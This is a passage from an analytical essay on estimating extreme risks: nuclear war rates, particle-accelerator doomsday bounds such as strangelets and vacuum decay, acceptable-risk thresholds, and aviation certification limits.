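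Hellman later preferred a simpler argument, which he gives in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020). At 10 percent a year, the chance of getting through 60 years without a nuclear war would have been less than 1 in 500, so that rate is almost certainly too high. A rate of 0.1 percent seems too low to him, because it would mean that present policies could continue for about a thousand years before a war. In that time there would be about 15 crises like that of 1962, and he expects at least one of them to end in nuclear war. That leaves 1 percent, by which he means about 0.3 to 3 percent. The upper limit comes from the decades without a nuclear war, while the lower one depends on how dangerous such crises are. With one crisis every 66 years, a rate of 0.1 percent a year means that each has about a 1 in 15 chance of ending in war.

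Hellman's case that the risk is unacceptable doesn't depend on a precise estimate. Designers of modern nuclear power plants aim for at most a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure per year, so a 1 percent yearly risk of nuclear war is like living among 10,000 such plants. Hellman suspects that most people would accept no more than 1 in 10,000 a year. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Acceptable Nuclear Risks*, he applies a criterion from a 1957 report by Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, to get a limit of about 1 in 200,000. The two limits differ by a factor of 20, but 1 percent a year is at least 100 times either one.

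Even if the yearly risk of nuclear war under deterrence exceeds an acceptable limit, that does not show what to do instead. Defenders of deterrence fear that the proposed reforms would make war more likely, and James Schlesinger, a former US defence secretary, expected to need deterrence "more or less in perpetuity". Hellman replies that nobody can reject an alternative as too risky without knowing how risky the present policy is.

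### False alarms and expert forecasts

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models a single route to war in more detail, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what its leaders believe is a counterattack. The model is a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident. It adds the rates of events when any one of them would be enough, and multiplies the rate of the first event by the probabilities of the others when all of them must happen.

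In the American warning system, a signal from one kind of sensor triggers a first conference. Confirmation by a second kind triggers a second conference, and high confidence in the warning triggers a third, which includes the president. Between 1977 and 1983 there were 43 to 255 first-level conferences a year, and either none or two second-level ones. Barrett and colleagues know of no third-level conference in the United States and only one rough equivalent in Russia, in 1995, when a Norwegian scientific rocket looked like a missile and Russian leaders considered whether to respond.

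They took 2 percent as the most likely value for the chance that a US–Russian crisis starts in any year. They assumed that a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days and that weaker evidence of an attack could be enough for a launch during that time. They ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges. The mean risk was 2 percent a year and the median 0.9 percent, with 90 percent of the results between 0.02 and 7 percent. If leaders never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the mean falls to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent. So about half the mean risk in the main version of the model comes from crises, although the two countries are assumed to be in crisis on fewer than two days in a thousand.

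The median is close to Hellman's 1 percent, but this is weak confirmation. Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from him, and his figure covers every cause of war while theirs covers only false alarms. Their result also depends on how likely leaders are to launch after a serious false alarm, something no leader has done. They began by treating every probability from zero to 100 percent as equally likely, then adjusted for the times leaders held back. With only one such case, this method gives an average launch probability of one in three. Barrett and colleagues say their methods are better at producing a range than a best estimate.

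People who forecast the outcome directly tend to give lower numbers. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The experts' median answer was 5 percent and the superforecasters' was 1 percent. The paper also lists older surveys. In one from 2005, 79 security experts gave a median probability of 20 percent for a nuclear attack within ten years, and none occurred in that time.

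| Estimate | Event | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Full-scale nuclear war | 0.3–3% |
| Barrett and colleagues | US or Russian launch after a false alarm | 0.02–7%, median 0.9% |
| 2005 survey | Any nuclear attack, including by terrorists | 2.2% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | At least 10 million deaths | about 0.25% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | At least 10 million deaths | about 0.05% |

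The estimates differ partly because they cover different events. Most respondents in 2005 expected the attack to come from terrorists, and a terrorist bomb would probably not kill 10 million people. But a full-scale war would certainly kill that many, so the superforecasters' median conflicts with Hellman's whole range.

### What 81 quiet years rule out

If the rate has been constant at λ per year, the chance of 81 years without a nuclear war is e^(−81λ).

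| Constant rate per year | Chance of 81 quiet years |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 3.7% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.03% |

Statisticians usually reject a hypothesis at the 95 percent level if the observed result would have less than a 5 percent chance under it. By that standard, we can reject any constant rate above about 3.7 percent a year. This bound is roughly three divided by the number of years without a nuclear war, because e^(−3) is about 5 percent.

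The chance that the true rate is below 3.7 percent also depends on how plausible each rate was before anyone looked at the record, so it is not necessarily 95 percent. The record also doesn't help much in choosing between low rates. It is only about twice as likely if the rate is 0.1 percent a year as if it is 1 percent, so someone who started with even odds between the two should now give 1 percent about a one-in-three chance.

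The bound also depends on when the count starts. Only one country had nuclear weapons until 1949, and Hellman dates nuclear deterrence from 1955. Starting the count in 1955 would raise the bound to 4.2 percent. Barrett and colleagues counted only the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, when the warning systems in their model were in place, and got 8 percent. The bound also relies on someone being around to count the years even if there had been a war. This assumption matters more for particle accelerators.

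Laplace's rule of succession gives a single estimate instead of a limit. If something has not happened in N years, its estimated chance of happening next year is 1/(N + 2). For 81 years, that is 1/83, or 1.2 percent. The rule assumes that the yearly probability is constant but unknown, and that before any evidence every value from zero to 100 percent was equally likely.

The second assumption is hard to defend. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that the rule would have given a 50 percent chance of nuclear war in 1950, the first year after two countries had the bomb. The essay suggests using 1/(N + M + 2) instead, choosing M to give a sensible probability for the first year, perhaps based on how often the two strongest countries have gone to war with each other. The estimate for next year is 0.75 percent if M is 50 and 0.09 percent if M is 1,000, so it still depends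 heavily on what one believed about the risk in 1949.

Laplace's rule can also give different answers depending on whether one counts in years or decades. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, correct this with a formula in which the chance of avoiding war for another t years, after T years without one, is 1/(1 + t/T). The chance of war next year is still 1.2 percent, but over the next 80 years it is 50 percent, compared with 62 percent if the risk were a constant 1.2 percent a year. The 80-year figure is lower because the rate is uncertain, which makes later years add less risk, as in the AI forecast. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* likewise argues against compounding an uncertain yearly estimate as if it were known. Hellman's 55 percent is therefore exact only for someone who is sure that the yearly risk is 1 percent.

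### Near misses

In some years without a nuclear war, leaders come close to starting one. Hellman compares each year to a coin toss. Every toss so far has come up peaceful, but in 1962 the coin teetered on its edge. He argues that analysts should learn from such near misses, as they could have from the tyre failures on Concorde, the supersonic airliner. Concorde had no fatal crash before July 2000, but its tyres failed at least 30 times as often as those of other jets, and about a tenth of the failures punctured a fuel tank. The crash that month began with a burst tyre and a punctured tank.

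The Cuban missile crisis had several such partial failures. American destroyer crews forced Soviet submarines to the surface without knowing that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. A crew member on one submarine later said that his captain had ordered a torpedo armed before others dissuaded him. Americans who advocated invading Cuba also did not know that the Soviet troops there had battlefield nuclear weapons.

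President Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, put them at 1 in 100. If such a crisis happens once every 66 years, Kennedy's figures imply a yearly risk of 0.5 to 0.8 percent, and Bundy's implies 0.015 percent. Hellman discounts Bundy's estimate because Bundy didn't know about the torpedoes. Kennedy didn't know about them either, so their discovery is a reason to raise both estimates rather than to prefer his. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* cites Kennedy's estimate to show how far guesses can differ even among people with the same information, and argues that there is no way to choose between them. That goes a little too far, because the torpedoes make Bundy's number harder to believe, though nobody can say how much higher it should be.

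In *What Are the Odds?* (2013), Lundgren used Bayes's theorem to combine three routes to nuclear war: a crisis, an accident or misperception, and a conventional war that escalates. He concluded that the expected probability of nuclear war over the previous 66 years had been above 50 percent, which corresponds to a constant rate of more than 1 percent a year. Baum, De Neufville and Barrett also worked from scenarios in *A model for the probability of nuclear war* (2018), but they did not estimate the probability because that would take more detailed analysis than one paper can provide.

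Near misses are also evidence that the last safeguards work. If there had been twelve independent near misses, each with a one-in-three chance of war, the chance of avoiding war every time would have been less than 1 percent. A long list of near misses therefore suggests that most were less dangerous than they look, unless people have been very lucky. Andrew Bennett, in a chapter of the same book as Hellman's, warns that the known cases are biased and incomplete because many records are still secret. He thinks a fuller list would help establish a lower bound on the risk. It would show that dangerous situations arise more often than the public record suggests, but it would also add more cases that ended without a war. Barrett and colleagues' model includes both effects. If they assume fewer past false alarms, the estimated risk falls by a smaller percentage than the number of alarms, because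 there are also fewer cases in which the system stopped a false alarm from going further.

### Why a quiet record says little about a rising rate

The bound of 3.7 percent and Laplace's rule both assume that next year will be as dangerous as the average past year. If the rate is rising, the same record is consistent with a much higher risk next year.

If the hazard rate doubles every year, last year carried half as much hazard as the coming year will, the year before that a quarter, and so on. These fractions add up to one, so the coming year carries as much cumulative hazard (H) as the whole past. The absence of nuclear war so far rules out a past H above 3.0 at the 95 percent level, however the risk was spread over time. With yearly doubling, H for the coming year could also be as high as 3.0, which means a 95 percent chance of war within twelve months.

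| Risk profile since 1945 | Highest chance of war next year that the record does not reject |
|---|---|
| Constant | 3.6% |
| Rising linearly from zero | 7.2% |
| Doubling every ten years | 19% |
| Doubling every year | 95% |

Nobody thinks the risk of nuclear war has doubled every year since 1945, but the calculation matters for newer dangers that may be growing quickly, where people are tempted to feel safe because nothing has happened yet.

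A quiet record also does little to show which profile is right. The first quiet year shifts the odds between the AI forecast's constant and yearly-doubling profiles by only about 1 percent, in favour of doubling. The shift grows to about 6 percent in the eighth year, then shrinks because the doubling rate has overtaken the constant one. After ten quiet years it is back to zero, since both profiles gave the same 90 percent chance of getting that far. Someone who was undecided between the profiles at the start would still be undecided, and would face a risk in the following year of 1 percent under the constant profile and about 10 percent under the doubling one.

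### Whether the nuclear rate is constant

Hellman does not believe that the risk has been constant. He thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk between 1955 and 2021, which would make it about 80 times as dangerous as an average month. He uses a constant rate anyway because nobody can tell when the next such month will come. This is reasonable for the risk over a lifetime, because the cumulative hazard H is the same whether the hazard is spread evenly or concentrated in a few weeks.

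It is less reasonable once a crisis has begun. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) compared the risk before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing it every year. A fifteenfold increase in his 1 percent would be 15 percent a year, more than the 10 percent he had called too high for the long-run average. The absence of nuclear war so far can't rule this out, because even at a rate of 15 percent a year, the chance of getting through any one year is 86 percent.

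Slower changes have both raised and lowered the risk. There were more than 25,000 nuclear weapons in 2009, according to *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think*, and 12,321 in early 2026, according to a digest by the campaign group Beyond Nuclear International (2026). Halving the number of weapons would make the worst possible war less destructive, but it doesn't necessarily halve the chance of a nuclear war.

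Arms control has weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The Geneva Graduate Institute's *Treaty Uncertainty* recounts that Russia suspended data exchanges and inspections in 2023. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. In GIS Reports' *Nuclear deterrence after arms control collapse*, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, is quoted calling the risk of nuclear use "the highest in decades". Without inspections, each side knows less about the other's forces and may be quicker to assume the worst, but nobody has measured how much this adds to the yearly rate.

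The experts Williams and colleagues surveyed thought the risk depended heavily on events. The median expert saw a 25 percent chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. For someone who held all the median views, the overall 5 percent would be a weighted average of 10 percent with an invasion and 3.3 percent without one. The median expert thought a violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk.

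If most of the hazard comes from crises, the 81 years are also a much smaller sample than they seem, because calm years provide little evidence about how crises end. After surviving one crisis like that of 1962, we can reject, at the 95 percent level, only a chance above 95 percent that such a crisis ends in nuclear war. After surviving three, we could reject only chances above 63 percent.

An average over calm and crisis years also doesn't show how much risk leaders accept during crises. If the chance of war in October 1962 was one in three, spread over 13 days, the daily risk was about 3 percent, more than a thousand times Hellman's average of 1 in 36,500 a day. On Bundy's lower estimate, the daily risk was still nearly 30 times that average. Yet leaders who took a one-in-three chance of war once every 66 years, and no risk at any other time, would average only about half a percent a year.

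## Particle accelerators: how small must a risk to everyone be?

Physicists have put the yearly risk that a particle accelerator destroys the Earth below one in a trillion, far lower than any estimate for nuclear war. If current theory is right, the risk is zero. Physicists have still argued about it, because it isn't obvious how small a risk of killing everyone must be to be acceptable, or how anyone could show that the risk is that small.

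Much of the argument concerned the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State that smashed gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. It ran from 2000 until February 2026, according to WSHU's *Brookhaven National Laboratory’s collider goes out with a bang* (2026). In July 1999, *Scientific American* printed a reader's letter about black holes at Brookhaven. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that there was "a speculative but quite respectable possibility" of strangelets, particles of a new form of matter. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that he thought a strangelet disaster was "not plausible", but that the press took up the question. Brookhaven's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger.

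### Strangelets and vacuum decay

Ordinary matter contains two kinds of quark, up and down. Strange matter would also contain strange quarks, and nobody knows whether it can be stable. A strangelet, or small piece of strange matter, with a positive charge would gather electrons and sit harmlessly in solid matter like an unusual atom. A negative one would attract and absorb a positively charged atomic nucleus. It might then capture electrons until its charge was negative again, absorb another nucleus, and so on. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, describe such a strangelet sinking to the centre of the Earth and consuming the planet, leaving a ball about 100 metres in radius.

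Vacuum decay would be worse. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a violent enough collision might create a bubble of the lower state, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and two colleagues dismissed black holes quickly, because gravity in a RHIC collision would be too weak by a factor of about 10^22. They spent most of the report on strangelets, which are small lumps of strange matter. A disaster would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, strangelets to last long enough to do damage, the strangelets to be negatively charged, and a collision to be able to make one. The physicists considered all four conditions unlikely. Strangelets are cold and the collisions are extremely hot, so making one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace.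 One model of how particles clump together gave a chance of about 2×10^−35 that RHIC would make a dangerous strangelet in its planned ten years.

### The evidence from cosmic rays

The physicists also had an argument that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays are fast particles, some of them heavy nuclei, that have been colliding with each other and with planets and stars for billions of years. If such collisions could cause a catastrophe, they should have caused one already.

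Jaffe and colleagues count about 10^47 collisions of iron nuclei, at energies like RHIC's, that happened near enough and long enough ago for any vacuum decay they triggered to have reached us. They expected RHIC to make 2×10^11 collisions in ten years. Dividing RHIC's collisions by the natural ones gives a bound of 2×10^−36 on the chance that RHIC would trigger vacuum decay. Counting only collisions of nuclei as heavy as gold gives a bound of 2×10^−26.

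For strangelets, they used the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield its iron-rich surface and has not turned into strange matter in five billion years. The bound depends on which collisions count as equivalent to RHIC's:

| Collisions on the Moon | Bound on the risk over RHIC's planned ten years |
|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the energy of an older accelerator | 2×10^−11 |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, at the older energy | 2×10^−6 |
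| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 10^−5 |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 (no bound) |

They took the lowest figure most seriously because they expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies. The conditions most like RHIC's give no bound.

The Moon argument also has a weakness, because a strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would probably fly off at great speed and break up in the lunar soil. RHIC's beams met head-on, so a strangelet could have emerged almost at rest and survived. Dar and colleagues therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into the gas that forms new stars and later destroy the stars in explosions like supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, which gives an upper bound on the risk of 2×10^−9 per year of running RHIC.

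That argument has loopholes too. A strangelet might last long enough to start a reaction on Earth but decay before it could reach a star. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Adrian Kent, a mathematical physicist at Cambridge, adds that strangelets might become harmless after absorbing the hydrogen found in space, yet keep growing among the heavier nuclei on Earth. He was playing devil's advocate and did not challenge the theoretical case against strangelets.

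Both groups misjudged what their bounds meant. Dar and colleagues concluded that it would be "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". But a risk of 2×10^−9 a year for 500 million years gives a cumulative hazard of 1, or a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth. Kent (2003) pointed out this mistake in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. He also noted that the first version of the Brookhaven report had described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The Brookhaven physicists removed the phrase. According to Physics Today's *Experts dismiss doomsday scenarios for RHIC*, they had at first counted "existing empirical evidence" among the things that firmly excluded a catastrophe. In the revised version, they rely on physical theory to rule out a catastrophe and treat cosmic-ray evidence as additional support.

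Kent later noted that the Moon bounds are also weaker than they seem. If the risk were exactly at the bound, the Moon would still have had a 37 percent chance of surviving. A bound at the 95 percent confidence level, like the one for nuclear war, would be three times as high.

The bounds are also based on ten years of operation and 200 billion collisions. RHIC ran for 25 years and made over 300 trillion collisions, about 1,500 times as many. That total includes collisions between protons, which were not the source of the concern about strangelets, so the bounds need to rise by a factor of less than 1,500.

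### What survivors can infer from the age of the Earth

The cosmic-ray argument about vacuum decay relies on our having survived so far. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, object that observers can only find themselves in places that have escaped destruction. Even if vacuum decay typically destroyed a region of space every 10,000 years, the few observers left would find no vacuum decay in their past.

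*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a toy model to show how this can distort a historical record. Suppose half of all planets suffer a certain catastrophe, and intelligent life then evolves on only a tenth of them, but on all of the undamaged planets. Of every 100 planets, 50 have observers and no catastrophe in their past, and 5 have observers who can find traces of one. Only 9 percent of inhabited planets have such traces, although the true chance of the catastrophe was 50 percent. If intelligent life never evolved on damaged planets, no observers would find traces, however common the catastrophe was.

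Whether this biases survivors' estimates is disputed. Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that it doesn't. Much depends on whether one's existence counts as evidence. Suppose every planet survives in a safe universe, but only one in a million survives in a dangerous universe. Someone who treats being alive as evidence should favour the safe universe by a million to one, but someone who thinks only that there were bound to be survivors somewhere, and that any survivor would see the same thing, has no reason to favour it.

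Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence that would satisfy even the second person. For strangelets and black holes, they pointed to the survival of other planets and very old stars, whose destruction would probably not have killed us. Vacuum decay leaves no such evidence, because its bubble would arrive at the same moment as the light from it, so for that risk they used the date when the Earth formed.

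Their derivation assumes that vacuum decay strikes any place at a constant rate, on average once every τ years. The chance that a place is still intact at time t after the Big Bang is then e^(−t/τ). They multiplied an astronomical estimate of when habitable planets form by this probability. The result, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one, shows when observers should expect their own planet to have formed. They didn't need to know how long intelligent life takes to evolve, provided it takes the same time on early and late planets.

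If vacuum decay is frequent, almost all observers live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed late, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If the mean time to a catastrophe, τ, were 2.5 billion years, an observer would have only a 5 percent chance of living on a planet that formed as late as the Earth or later. The chance would be 1 percent if τ were 1.6 billion years, and 0.1 percent if it were 1.1 billion years. Tegmark and Bostrom conclude that natural catastrophes of this kind happen at most about once per billion years, or 10^−9 a year.

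To extend this to accelerators, they cite the Brookhaven report's claim that nature triggers such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as an accelerator would. Dividing 10^−9 by 1,000 gives a bound of 10^−12 a year, which they call "reassuringly small".

### Testing Kent's reply

Kent's reply, *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, disputes both numbers. Against the bound of 10^−9, he argues that if planets face a constant hazard rate from the time they form, those that form early and those that form late have the same chance of surviving until observers evolve. We could then infer nothing about the rate from the Earth's formation date.

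For example, suppose a catastrophe strikes once every billion years on average, and compare the Earth with a planet that formed 4.1 billion years earlier. If the danger is strangelets, each planet has a 1 percent chance of surviving the 4.6 billion years it takes observers to appear. If the danger is vacuum decay, the region of space also has to survive until the planet forms, so the earlier planet is e^4.1, or about 60, times as likely to have observers. So Kent is right about dangers that act only on existing planets, and Tegmark and Bostrom's derivation works for vacuum decay. In the extended version of their paper, they use the formation date only for vacuum decay and thank Kent for spotting loopholes.

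Kent also disputes the factor of 1,000. He writes that, on the Brookhaven physicists' more cautious assumptions, an accelerator's risk is only known to be less than a tenth of the natural risk. Jaffe and colleagues state neither factor, but readers can calculate one from their collision counts.

They expected about 2×10^10 collisions a year at RHIC. In their most favourable case, iron on iron at the older energy, the Moon has had the equivalent of 10^22 collisions in five billion years, or 2×10^12 a year, which is 100 times RHIC's rate. For iron on iron at RHIC's energy, the Moon gets only about 4 million a year, a 5,000th of RHIC's rate. These figures assume that strangelets are a million times less likely to survive on the Moon, where they can break up in the soil, than at RHIC. Without that assumption, the Moon's rate in the first case would be 100 million times RHIC's. The cautious cases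 therefore don't support 1,000, or even Kent's 10.

For vacuum decay, the factor is far larger than 1,000. The bound for gold-like nuclei implies about 10^37 natural collisions in about 14 billion years, which averages 4×10^16 times RHIC's yearly rate. If natural collisions trigger vacuum decay at a rate of at most 10^−9 a year, RHIC's risk would be below about 3×10^−26 a year. The figure of 10^−12 is therefore much too high for vacuum decay and unproven for strangelets, which were the main worry at RHIC.

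### From radiation policy to 10^−15 a year

Kent also denies that 10^−12 a year is reassuringly small. He gave his reasons in the 2003 paper, which is about how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead.

Kent begins with expected deaths, the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. With a world population of about six billion at the time, Dar and colleagues' ten-year bound of 2×10^−8 allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the Moon bound of 10^−5 allows up to 60,000. These are upper limits, and the true number may be zero, but anyone who relies on the bound alone has to be willing to go ahead even if the risk is as high as the bound permits. Kent thinks no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent answers that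 ordinary risk analysis treats a small chance of many deaths as at least as bad as the certainty of fewer deaths, when the expected number is the same.

For a numerical limit, he turns to British policy on nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board told operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below 10^−6 a year for the people most exposed, typically a few to a few hundred. Kent takes five people as a typical number of deaths:

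10^−6 × 5 = 5×10^−6 expected deaths a year

5×10^−6 ÷ 6,000,000,000 ≈ 8×10^−16, or roughly 10^−15 a year.

A limit of 10^−15 a year is a thousand times lower than Tegmark and Bostrom's bound. For today's population of eight billion, the same calculation gives a limit of 6×10^−16 a year.

Kent thinks the limit should be lower still. If society regards the death of everyone as a thousand times worse than six billion separate deaths, the limit falls to about 10^−18 a year. It falls much further if future people count. Ten billion people at a time, each living for 100 years, would add up to 10^17 lives over the billion years the Earth may remain habitable. That is about ten million times the present population, so the limit becomes 10^−22 a year.

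### Where a critic can disagree

The weakest step is the move from five people to everyone. The Board's limit applies to the risk that each exposed individual faces, whether the group has five members or 300. Applying the same 10^−6 to each person on Earth would set the limit for killing everyone at 10^−6 a year, which allows 6,000 expected deaths a year. That seems far too lax, but to reject it Kent needs a separate premise, that the limit should fall in proportion to the number of people who would die together. Even with that premise, the result depends on which of the policy's figures are used. With a group of 300, and the Board's absolute limit of 10^−5 instead of its target of 10^−6, the result is 5×10^−13.

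The calculation also leaves out benefits. Suppose RHIC's research had a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a discovery that saved a million lives. The expected gain would be a thousandth of a life, 200 times the expected deaths that Kent's limit allows in a year. Kent accepts part of this objection, but he notes that research can also have unforeseen and very harmful consequences. He adds that benefits can at most justify taking a risk. They don't show that the risk is negligible, as the physicists had claimed.

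Other critics compare the risk with natural ones. An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once every 100 million years, and Kent estimates that the yearly risk of extinction from such an impact is about 10^−9. People involved in policy at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk would be acceptable if it were smaller than the risk from asteroids. Kent replies that an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more people die naturally. People may also be able to deflect asteroids.

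| Rule | Highest yearly chance of killing everyone |
|---|---|
| Same risk to each individual as in radiation policy | 10^−6 |
| No more than the risk from asteroids | 10^−9 |
| Same expected deaths as in radiation policy | 10^−15 |
| Same, counting future lives | 10^−22 |

The rules differ by a factor of 10^16, and we can't use physics to decide which one is right. Someone who doesn't count preventing future lives as a loss can reject the last row but still accept the one above it.

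The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly used a much looser limit during the Second World War. In an interview published in 1959, he said he would not have gone ahead with the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of destroying life on Earth had been more than three in a million. With roughly 2.3 billion people alive at the time, this limit would have allowed about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton may have thought winning the war justified the risk. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made up the number.

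### When the calculation may be wrong

A threshold of 10^−15 also assumes that someone can tell whether an experiment meets it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety calculation gives the probability of catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed).

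When the calculated risk is tiny, the second part can be much larger than the first. Suppose someone calculates a risk of 10^−12 a year:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Yearly chance of catastrophe if it is | Overall yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10^−6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 10^−9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion | 1.1×10^−12 |

In the first row, the overall risk is a million times the calculated one, and the overall risk would still be 10^−6 if the calculation had given 10^−26. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^−40 for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), RHIC's more powerful successor at CERN. Nobody can be sure enough of an argument to take such a number as the actual risk.

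A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Dar and colleagues' supernova argument has about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3 percent chance of at least one error. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

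Errors have also been found in the safety arguments for accelerators. RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that its safety argument ignored observer selection. Kent then found a mistake in their correction. His own 2003 paper overstated one of the Brookhaven bounds by a factor of two, an error that went uncorrected until a reader queried it twelve years later.

The chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. A flaw in a safety argument is not evidence of danger. Jaffe and colleagues argue that the assumptions that defeat their bound from the Moon don't make it any more likely that RHIC could produce a dangerous strangelet. There is no evidence that stable strange matter exists anywhere. A critic could reasonably say that 1 in 1,000 is far too high for the second column. Ord and colleagues reply that the critic would need a substantive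 argument for a much lower number. For the LHC, they show that if the limit were 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent.

RHIC's safe operation doesn't help much with this estimate. Even if the true risk had been 1 in 1,000 a year, RHIC would have had a 97.5 percent chance of running for 25 years without a catastrophe.

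An unknown error in the calculation could make the true risk much higher than 10^−12, but could lower it by at most 10^−12. With larger probabilities, the error could be large in either direction. A ten percent forecast of catastrophe from AI is far more likely to be wrong than a calculation in physics, but the true risk could be well below ten percent as well as well above it.

If tiny probabilities matter this much, almost any activity may seem unacceptable once someone claims that it could destroy the world, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) treats the problem as irrelevant to AI, since the claimed probabilities there are far from tiny. Ord and colleagues use the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of any way this could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. A collider is different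 because physicists have described specific ways it might cause a disaster.

The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. The LHC's defenders had three arguments that any black holes it made would be harmless. Black holes that small should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should carry an electric charge, and the Earth would already have stopped many charged ones made by cosmic rays, without harm. If they were both stable and neutral, the dangerous kinds would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a billion. But they are not fully independent, because one mistake about gravity could undermine more than one of them.

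CERN's own safety report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), also uses cosmic rays. It calculates that cosmic-ray collisions on Earth have already matched about 100,000 LHC research programmes, "and the planet still exists". Three years earlier, Tegmark and Bostrom had criticised inferring safety from Earth's survival. The report's evidence from other stars is better, because people would be here to notice if some of those stars had disappeared.

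Showing that a collider meets Kent's limit of 10^−15 a year is very hard, even with good independent arguments. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all the arguments fail together, the risk in that case must be below 10^−12 a year. The calculations behind the arguments can't establish this, because in that case they would be wrong.

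## Aircraft and nuclear reactors: how regulators set numerical limits

Kent took his limit for colliders from a policy on nuclear waste. Regulators have had numerical limits for aircraft and nuclear reactors for decades, and enough aircraft have crashed and reactors melted down to compare the limits with the accident record. These limits are far looser than Kent's 10^−15 a year, partly because no crash or meltdown can kill everyone.

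### One in a billion per flight hour

American rules require a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems, which would normally destroy the aircraft and kill several people, to be "extremely improbable". The US aviation regulator, the FAA, puts this at about 10^−9, or one in a billion, per flight hour in its guide for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

The number goes back to the 1960s and the certification of Concorde. The British regulator reasoned as follows:

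- Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, a rate of 10^−6.
- Roughly a tenth of them came from the aircraft's own systems, so all system failures together could have a rate of 10^−7.
- An aircraft had at most 100 different system failures that could be catastrophic, so each could have a hundredth of that, or 10^−9.

In the last step, the regulator assumed a round number of failures and gave each an equal share of the total allowed probability, because adding up the probabilities of every hazard had proved impractical.

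Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts 78.3 million flight hours in 2025, excluding turboprops and jets built in China or the former Soviet Union. If every jet had one possible failure exactly at the limit, that failure would cause a catastrophe about once every 13 years. With 100 such failures, there would be about eight catastrophes a year. That is more than twice the actual rate of fatal jet accidents from all causes, since Boeing records 31 between 2016 and 2025, or about three a year. Presumably the actual rate is lower because most possible failures are much less likely than the limit allows. The FAA says its numerical limits are not goals for the accident rate.

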